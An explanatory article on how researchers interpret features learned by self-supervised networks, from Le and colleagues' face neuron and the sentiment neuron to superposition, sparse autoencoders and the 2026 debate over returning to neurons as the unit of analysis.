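# Interpreting high-level features learned by unsupervised deep networks outside image data

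## Features that networks learn without labels

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers the previous layer produced. If the input is a sequence, such as a text, the neuron has a separate activation at each position. A training algorithm, rather than a person, determines what each neuron computes. It adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons, until the network does well at some measurable task.

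In supervised training, people label the data with the right answers, for instance by marking which photographs contain a dog. Unsupervised training, which recent authors mostly call self-supervised training, uses no such labels. A feature is a property of the input that some part of a network represents. Networks trained without labels still develop neurons, or combinations of neurons, whose activations track features that people have words for, such as the presence of a face or the tone of a product review. In a supervised network, at least the output neurons have known meanings because they correspond to the labels. In an unsupervised network, researchers have to work out what the features represent after training.

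### Training tasks made from the data

In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) gives the example of a language model that predicts the next word of a sentence. The text already contains that word, so nobody has to supply it.

The oldest task of this sort is reconstruction. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which turns the input into a list of activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. The network would learn nothing from plain copying, so designers make the task harder. They may allow only a few neurons to be active at once, or damage the input and train the network to rebuild the undamaged version, as in a denoising autoencoder.

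Masked prediction hides part of the input and has the network fill the gap, while next-item prediction has it predict what follows. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) explains that a network doing masked prediction can use everything that remains visible, but one doing next-item prediction can use only what came earlier.

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar activations and other images different ones. The network doesn't have to rebuild the image. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the goal as a mapping that is insensitive to different "views" of the data. Some later methods, which *Lifelong Representations* (2026) classes as non-contrastive, match the two views without comparing them to other images, so they need other safeguards to stop the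 network from giving every input the same activations.

The training task affects which features a network learns. Rebuilding raw input may pull a network towards fine detail and away from meaning, according to *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026). In contrastive learning, the designer chooses which alterations to the input the network should learn to ignore, so training draws on human knowledge about the data even without labels.

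### A face neuron from unlabelled video frames

Until about 2012, most unsupervised methods learned only simple features such as detectors of edges and blobs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) tested whether a much larger network could develop a face detector from unlabelled pictures. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, at 200 by 200 pixels, and trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 machines for three days.

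The network had nine layers, made by repeating one stage of three layers three times. In each stage, the filtering layer computes weighted sums over small patches of its input. A pooling layer then takes the square root of the summed squares of neighbouring filter outputs, so that its activation changes little when a pattern slides from one filter to the next. The last layer of the stage evens out local contrast. For each stage, training minimised

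$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\left\lVert W_2W_1^{T}x^{(i)}-x^{(i)}\right\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j\left(W_1^{T}x^{(i)}\right)^2}\right)$$

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th example, W₁ the encoding weights, W₂ the decoding weights, H_j the fixed weights of the j-th pooling neuron, and ε a small constant. The formula has two terms, neither of which is specific to faces. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, weighted by λ = 0.1, favours solutions in which few pooling neurons are active and each one combines filters that respond to similar things.

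To find a face neuron, Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed random other objects. For every neuron they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds, counted an image as a face if the activation exceeded the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. The best neuron reached 81.7%. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, so the neuron made roughly half as many errors. The best neuron in the same network before training scored 67.0%, the best first-layer neuron 71.0%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters cut from the training images 74.0%.

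Le and colleagues did not use labels in training, but they did use them to pick one neuron out of a very large number and to score it. They did both on the same images, which somewhat inflates the neuron's accuracy of 81.7%. The simple filters were also chosen as the best of many candidates at the best of 20 thresholds, so comparing the neuron with them is fairer than taking the 81.7% alone. The procedure can only find features for which the experimenter already has labelled examples, so it would have missed a neuron that responded just as reliably to something nobody thought to test.

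Another control showed that the face neuron depended on faces in the training data. When Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a standard face-detection program found a face and trained the network again, the best neuron reached only 72.5% accuracy, slightly worse than the simple filters. They also searched the original network for neurons that responded to other things common on YouTube. One neuron detected cat faces with about 75% accuracy and another detected human bodies with about 77%, compared with roughly 68% for the best filters. The image they constructed to activate the face neuron most strongly resembled a face.

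Later papers differ on whether units need training to respond selectively to faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that, in networks with random weights, about 250 of the 43,264 units in one layer respond significantly more to faces than to other images. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* applies a much stricter statistical threshold and finds such units only after training. Some weak preference for faces may therefore come from the architecture alone, so the 67.0% baseline is useful for judging what training contributes.

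Labels seem to sharpen features. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) compared two image networks of the same design, DINOv2, which was trained without labels, and ViT-Base, which was trained with them. Using only whether each activation was positive or negative, they could detect 9 of 12 broad image classes in DINOv2 and 11 of 12 in ViT-Base. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) finds that in larger image models, one group of neurons becomes more selective while the rest become less so.

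### What makes a feature high-level

A feature is high-level to the extent that it stays the same under many changes to the raw input that leave the represented object present. For example, moving a face a few centimetres across a photograph changes a large share of the pixels, but a high-level feature for faces would stay the same. The feature must also change when the face is removed, since a neuron with a constant activation would represent nothing.

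Le and colleagues measured how a face-detecting neuron responds when a face is shifted, rescaled or turned away from the camera. They used ten pictures of faces for the first two changes and ten sequences of turning heads for the third. The neuron's average activation stayed high across a range of each change. Ten faces is a small sample, but turning a head is a demanding test because no simple operation on the pixels of the front view produces the side view.

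An extreme case is the "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain, which responds to photographs of the actress, sketches of her and her written name, but not to other names. OpenAI cites it in its work on similar neurons in artificial networks. In medical records, the same patient's type 2 diabetes may appear as a laboratory value, a billing code or a phrase in a doctor's note, and a high-level feature for diabetes would similarly have to respond to all of these.

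### The sentiment neuron

The next well-known example came from text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, in effect the next character. The network was recurrent, meaning that it read the text in order and updated a running summary, held in 4,096 neurons, at every character.

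Radford and colleagues then used the final state of that summary to represent a whole review, and trained a simple classifier on labelled reviews to tell favourable from unfavourable ones. The training method penalised the classifier for relying on many neurons, and it used surprisingly few. For one of these neurons, the distribution of activations on IMDB film reviews had two separate humps, one for each kind of review. A single threshold on this neuron classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 neurons.

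The neuron's value depended on more than the number of positive words. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) shows that it jumps at words such as "best" and "horrendous" and also changes at the ends of sentences. In a sentence saying that nearly everything "got lost in the film", the larger drop came at the end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion by itself.

It is less clear why such a neuron exists. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network learns to track whether a reviewer is pleased because this helps it predict what the reviewer will write next, but they leave the question open. They add that this type of network handles each neuron's value separately, which may lead it to store a property in one neuron rather than spread it over many, as another design would. The training data also mattered, as the network did well on film and product reviews but poorly at judging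 whether two picture captions had similar meanings.

### Deep Patient

Research on hospital records focused less on individual neurons and more on how useful the whole set was. *Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) used the records of about 700,000 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and described each patient with 41,072 numbers. These covered age, sex and race; counts of diagnoses, medications, procedures and laboratory tests; and a summary of the topics in doctors' notes.

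Miotto and colleagues trained a stack of three denoising autoencoders. Each computes a code y = s(Wx̃ + b) from a damaged input x̃ and a reconstruction z = s(Wᵀy + b′) from the code, where s is a function that maps numbers to the range from 0 to 1. Training brings z close to the undamaged input x. They damaged the input by setting a random share of its entries to zero, which they liken to diagnoses or drugs that were never recorded. They used the top autoencoder's code, a list of 500 numbers, as the patient's new description.

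To test these 500 features, they trained a separate classifier for each of 78 diseases on 200,000 other patients, then predicted which of 76,214 test patients would receive a new diagnosis within a year. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a patient who goes on to develop the disease gets a higher score than one who does not; guessing gives 0.5. The learned features averaged 0.773 and the raw records 0.659. Results ranged from 0.907 for diabetes with complications to below 0.6 for high blood pressure.

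That is good evidence that the 500 features together hold medically relevant information, but we learn almost nothing from it about any one of them. Miotto and colleagues remark that features learned by neural networks are "not easily interpretable", and they left the question of what rules the network had found for later work. The input also recorded how often a laboratory test took place but not its result, so a feature that predicts illness might partly reflect how closely doctors were already watching the patient.

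### Response, information and use

Asking what a feature means can involve three different questions. The first is which inputs increase its activation. The second is what someone who saw only the activation could guess about the input. The third is what the network uses the feature for, meaning how the output would change if the activation were different. Evidence about one of these is often mistaken for evidence about another.

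Earlier researchers called a neuron an object detector if, for example, 50 of the 60 images that activated it most showed lamps. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examined such neurons in image networks trained with labels, across the whole range of activations and not just the highest. The most selective neurons failed to respond to many images of their supposed object, responded to many images of other things, or both. So even if a neuron responds strongly to lamps, its activation does not necessarily indicate a lamp reliably.

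A network also does not necessarily use the information that its activations carry. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's proposal that a network represents a property only if its activations carry information about the property and the network uses that information in its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features that a small trained classifier relied on with features that strongly affected a language model's own true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered to both the classifier and the model's answers flipped those answers far more often than removing an equal number that mattered only to the classifier.

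Researchers have run several of these tests on the sentiment neuron, with results that at first seem contradictory. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the neuron from the activations given to the sentiment classifier and retrained it. Accuracy went from 91.76% to 91.87% on one standard set of film reviews and fell by less than a percentage point on three other datasets. A classifier given 100 randomly chosen neurons usually did better than one given only the sentiment neuron. So the neuron carries a lot of information about sentiment, but other neurons carry much of the same information. Because Donnelly and Roegiest changed only the classifier's input, their experiment doesn't show what the network itself does with the neuron when it predicts text.

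Radford and colleagues let the network write reviews while they held the neuron at +1 or at −1. It produced mostly favourable text in one case and mostly unfavourable text in the other, though some of the negative reviews still contained kind sentences. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found something similar in later language models, which were also trained to predict the next item of text. In these models, sentiment lies along a weighted combination of neurons. The network plainly depends on this feature, because removing the combination from the activations cut accuracy at judging film reviews from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%.

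A feature can respond to text about one subject and make the model write about another. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a language model feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Increasing its activation makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation would have suggested alone.

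A successful intervention shows that a component affects behaviour, but not what job the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction because the same effect can fit several accounts of the job. For example, holding the sentiment neuron at −1 makes the network produce complaints. This would happen if the neuron stored a running estimate of the reviewer's mood for other neurons to use, or if it simply made unfriendly words more likely.

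## What counts as a feature: neurons, directions and dictionary entries

In the network trained on Amazon reviews, one neuron tracked sentiment, while in later language models a weighted combination of neurons did. So before researchers can explain a network's features, they have to decide where to look for them. They have mostly looked at single neurons, directions, and the entries of a learned dictionary. The choice affects how many features a layer seems to have and how readable they look, and it became the subject of an open dispute in late 2026.

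### Three candidate units

For a given input, the activations of a layer's m neurons form a list of m numbers, h = (h₁, …, h_m). The network already computes these numbers, so a researcher can read them without training anything else.

A direction is a list of m weights, d = (d₁, …, d_m), usually scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations, d·h = d₁h₁ + … + d_mh_m. For example, if three neurons have activations (2, 0, 1), the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has an activation of 2. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A layer has m neurons but infinitely many directions, so researchers need a method for finding the meaningful ones.

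A dictionary entry is one of many directions that a second network learns together, so that on any input a few of them, each scaled by some amount, add up to roughly h. The second network also computes this amount, which is called the entry's activation. It usually differs from the weighted sum d·h because the second network sets most activations to exactly zero.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when it makes sense to look for features in single neurons. Many layers apply a fixed function to each neuron's value separately, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. This sets the neurons apart from all other directions and may encourage features to line up with them. Other parts of a network, such as the list of numbers that represents a word, have no such function. One could mix together all the positions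 in that list and undo the mixing in the next set of weights without changing the network's outputs, so there is no reason to expect a single position to mean anything.

Both situations occur in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token by itself. Researchers call the units inside the MLP blocks the transformer's neurons, and each one passes through a function separately. The numbers in the residual stream do not, so researchers look for directions there.

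Researchers who treat features as directions usually also assume that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction, and that two features together are the sum of their vectors. Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples to both assumptions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. For the first, Hewitt trained one vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, including writing negative text, depending on how strongly it was added to the model's activations. For the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each produced one behaviour but whose sum produced an unrelated third.

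Hewitt searched for these vectors on purpose, so one could object that they are artificial. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a natural vector, but grants that some directions may behave as simply as people assume. The experiments don't measure how often a direction found in the ordinary way would behave less simply, but they are a reason to test a direction at several strengths before naming it.

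### Three features in two dimensions

The main reason for looking beyond neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest example has three features and two neurons. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 and place the arrows 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

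If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the two neurons together hold h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. The dot product w_i·h gives a reading of feature i. Each arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so each active feature disturbs the readings of the other two. A ReLU removes some of this interference by setting negative readings to zero.

| Feature strengths | Read back | After the threshold |
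|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | (0.9, −0.3, −0.6) | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The scheme recovers a single active feature exactly. It recovers two equally active features at half strength and loses a weak feature when a strong one is also active. Three equally active features cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If each feature is independently active on one input in a hundred, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of all inputs, that share is 57%.

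The example also shows why superposition would make neurons hard to interpret. The second neuron's activation is 0.87 × (x₂ − x₃), so it rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3, even if the two features are unrelated. With more neurons, features can interfere much less, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it as

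$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{T}Wx+b\right)$$

where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a list of constants that can cancel small amounts of interference. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the network had five dimensions for 20 features, some of which counted more towards its score than others. When all the features were active all the time, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer it stored more than five, at first by giving pairs of features exactly opposite directions. A network without the ReLU never did this.

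The experiment shows that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues chose the features and made them sparse. They say it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition either. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample: a network with one neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two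 unrelated meanings, even though the network has no overlapping directions.

Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons that they could not interpret cleanly.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer does hold features in superposition, a researcher would like to recover the separate features from the mixed activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It is an autoencoder like those described earlier, except that its input is the list of activations h from a network that has already been trained, and its code is longer than its input. The encoder computes the activations of n dictionary entries, where n is usually several times larger than m:

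$$f(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e\right)$$

The decoder then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of the entries' directions:

$$\hat h=b_d+\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i(h)\,d_i$$

W_e is the encoder's table of weights, b_d and b_e are lists of constants, and each d_i is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert f_i(h)\rvert$$

averaged over a very large number of activation lists. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, known as an L1 penalty, charges the autoencoder for every unit of activation that it uses, so it pays to describe each input with few entries. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. The directions need a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

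The penalty is essential because n is larger than m. Without it, infinitely many combinations of entries would add up to the same h, and nothing would favour the combination that matches the network's features. But the penalty also makes every active entry slightly too weak. If an input contains an amount a of a single entry, the autoencoder minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. A popular alternative, the top-k rule, drops the penalty and sets all but the k largest entries to zero for each input. The researcher then chooses the number of active entries directly, and the remaining activations do not shrink.

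Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder because more powerful methods for finding sparse combinations might recover features that the network itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP block, so it should separate features about as well as the network does. They also found that some entries stopped activating during training, so they periodically reset those entries to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

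### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary has no natural size, since the researcher chooses n. In a small dictionary, one entry may respond to all text about animals. In a larger one, separate entries for dogs, cats and horses may replace it, because each narrower entry fits its inputs more closely. Researchers call this splitting, and it means they can't treat the number of entries in a dictionary as the number of features in the network.

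Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and text about dogs activates both. A dictionary with one entry for each direction would describe this text with two activations of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. Another dictionary could keep the "animal" entry but replace "dog" with an entry that points halfway between the two directions. This entry alone describes the text perfectly with an activation of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, in which the "animal" entry stays at zero whenever the animal is a dog. The top-k rule also favors it, because the rule limits the number of active entries and the second dictionary needs one instead of two.

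Someone who examined the inputs that most activate the "animal" entry would see cats and horses and would probably label it "animals" without noticing the exception. This could matter a great deal in a medical network, where the entry for an illness might not activate for patients with its most common form. A good reconstruction score would not rule out this problem, because the reconstruction in the example is perfect.

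### How dictionaries became the standard tool

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that they had trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied the 4,096-entry dictionary most closely.

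They argue that the typical entry in this dictionary is interpretable, and that some entries match no single neuron. For each entry, they looked for an explanation that fitted both the text that activated it and its effect on the model's predictions. The effect on predictions is the more independent check, because the autoencoder's training did not use it. They also had a rater score the model's neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. After this paper, many researchers treated dictionaries as the natural way to study language models.

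Bricken and colleagues were more cautious, and took no position on whether a network is really made of dictionary entries or the entries are only a convenient description. They also reported having no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder was working. A dictionary trained from a different random start may contain different entries.

The reconstructions also lose a good deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the activations at one point in a language model with the output of a leading sparse autoencoder. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The damage had looked small in published results because they reported it as a change in loss, and a small change in loss can correspond to a large difference in computing power.

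By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to break whole networks into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives more weight to work that could help with safety problems within about 18 months.

### The case for returning to neurons

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Their evidence comes from image and language models, not from networks for tables or hospital records. The main image network learned from labelled pictures. The language models learned mostly by predicting the next token, although developers commonly train such models further on examples of good answers. Separate work compares neurons with dictionary entries in protein models.

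*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, starts with what superposition would imply. If a network combines features merely because they rarely occur together, then which features share a neuron is nearly arbitrary, and a researcher has to separate them before studying anything else. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped publish some of the original evidence for superposition but now thinks that evidence was misread.

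Part of it came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design and the weak tools of the time. Cammarata changed the design to help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and could then easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all kinds of car. If superposition were the cause, one would expect them to combine more unrelated things instead. This is good evidence that superposition did not cause the uninterpretable neurons in InceptionV1, though it doesn't establish what happens in networks of a different design.

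Another part was a small circuit in the same network, in which a car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature by combining those dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this, and knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to a neuron's job gradually expanding during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

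The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges in calling it a rough guide. It changes with how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. More generally, people are good at finding connections once they know there is something to connect. The history of the "do it yourself" neuron is convincing because Cammarata watched the neuron develop. Without such a history, one would want to know how often the same raters would link jobs taken at random from different neurons.

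### What the Goodfire measurements show

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests a different Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers consist of many small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

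This shows that on any given token most of these neurons contribute little, so an explanation can concentrate on the strong activations. It does not show that the strong activations have a single meaning, since neurons were polysemantic even in the earlier models with only one active neuron at a time. The result also does not count against superposition, because the weak readings in the 120-degree example are safe to discard too. Given Bushnaq's point about loss, a rise of 2.9% may represent a larger drop in ability than it appears to, although Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on the model's abilities as modest.

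They address meaning separately. For each neuron, they trace which earlier parts of the model drive it and which later parts use its output, then group its activations by these connections rather than by whether the texts look alike. They find that most neurons have either a single group or one group that accounts for nearly all of their effect. This method avoids judging by eye whether two texts are related. But it also changes the question, because a neuron that responds to two very different kinds of text can count as having one function if the model handles both the same way.

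Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. A description such as "places in the American West" would distinguish passages about Colorado from random passages, even if the neuron responded to no other state. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activations with ones simulated from its description, within the range of strong activations. Switching the neuron off does damage, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the most that such a replacement could repair. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

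Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries partly because they looked at the wrong numbers, according to Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, another language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs, for instance after "The athletes that the managers like". For a chosen set of neurons C, they replaced all other neurons' activations with their averages and computed

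$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the model's average preference for the correct verb, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron averaged. A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons reproduce the full preference.

Previous studies had measured neurons at the output of the MLP block, after the model has mixed them together. Using the activations inside the block cut the number of neurons needed by a factor of about 100. With a better ranking method as well, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, which matches what dictionary entries achieve. The sentences follow four fixed templates, so the result shows only that a narrow grammatical task can need as few neurons as dictionary entries. It does not show whether a person could say what each of the 200 neurons means.

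### What a neuron writes

Most research on polysemantic neurons examines the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines their outputs. A neuron in an MLP block may respond to many things, but it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation.

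In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. It has one clear effect on the output, though the texts that activate it look like an arbitrary mixture of hacking and scripture. An automatic description of those texts does not mention "John".

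The low figure is evidence against superposition, because if neurons held features in superposition, we would expect many of them to write several unrelated things each time they activated. The figure relies on the tool that Shone and Dunlap use to translate vectors into concepts, which could miss concepts that it can't express well in words. Neurons also still activate on unrelated inputs, so someone who used the "John" neuron to detect hacking would get false positives from text about Bible study.

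The practical results are consistent with this view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, selects neurons by both their inputs and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons' output vectors to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

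### Model size and the choice of text

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to their work, extends the measurement to 23 open models, 17 of which are dense, meaning they have no separate experts. It allows the same 2.9% rise in loss and measures how many neurons each model must keep per token.

| Dense model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
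|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In all four families, the share of neurons needed falls as models grow. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rises about twentyfold. Both sides can find support in this result, because larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a complete explanation of a single prediction would have to cover more neurons.

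According to the reply, the 7.8% of neurons kept in the Goodfire experiment may also not be typical. The experiment didn't prune one expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If one ranks all the active neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12% are enough.

Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token it is. Like the experiment it extends, the reply counts neurons without interpreting them, so it does not test Cammarata's 90% figure.

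*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different objection. Researchers study a network's insides partly to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The author would like to see descriptions tested on invented patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, on gibberish, and on prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The article reports no experiments, but its argument has some support from earlier research, which Shone and Dunlap cite as finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. Tigges and colleagues partly answer the objection by having text written to order that activates neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This tests whether a description is good enough to produce text that activates the neuron,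 but not whether the neuron also responds to something the description leaves out.

### Superposition outside the neurons

Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026, *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects it in the residual stream but not in the MLP blocks. Every layer has to pass its results through the residual stream, so the need for compression is much greater there. Superposition everywhere would also create more interference than a network could tolerate, and the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If Linsefors is right, neurons are suitable units inside the MLP blocks, while the residual stream still requires directions or dictionary entries.

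The connections between units would be hard to interpret in either case. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe neurons as polysemantic, but their main point applies even to a perfect set of features. Those features would have to interact through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Two features that are never active together can therefore appear strongly connected, and the connection may do nothing useful or even make the model's predictions slightly worse. A researcher could name every feature correctly and still misunderstand how they work together.

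## Preferred inputs: finding or making what a feature responds to most

Researchers usually start with a feature's preferred inputs, the inputs that activate it very strongly, whether the feature is a neuron, a direction or a dictionary entry. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles.

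With an artificial network, a researcher can search existing data for preferred inputs or construct new ones. Both methods count as feature visualisation, though many authors use the term only for construction. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reviews both for image networks.

### Searching and constructing

To find a feature's preferred inputs, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of inputs, records the feature's activation on each and keeps the few that activate it most, often nine. These examples are real photographs or sentences, so a reader can usually tell what is in them, but it can be harder to tell which part the feature responds to. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates the feature, it may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The strongest examples may also show only one of several things the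 feature responds to, and the collection may lack the input that would activate it most.

Activation maximisation constructs an input instead. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and Le and colleagues used it three years later to make the face-like image for their face neuron. The method looks for

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left(a(x)-R(x)\right)$$

where a(x) is the feature's activation on the input x, and R(x) is a penalty for inputs that look unnatural. It usually starts from random noise and repeats the step

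$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon_1\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}-\epsilon_2\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The first gradient gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The second does the same for the penalty, and ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes. Training a network uses much the same calculation, but changes the weights and keeps the images fixed.

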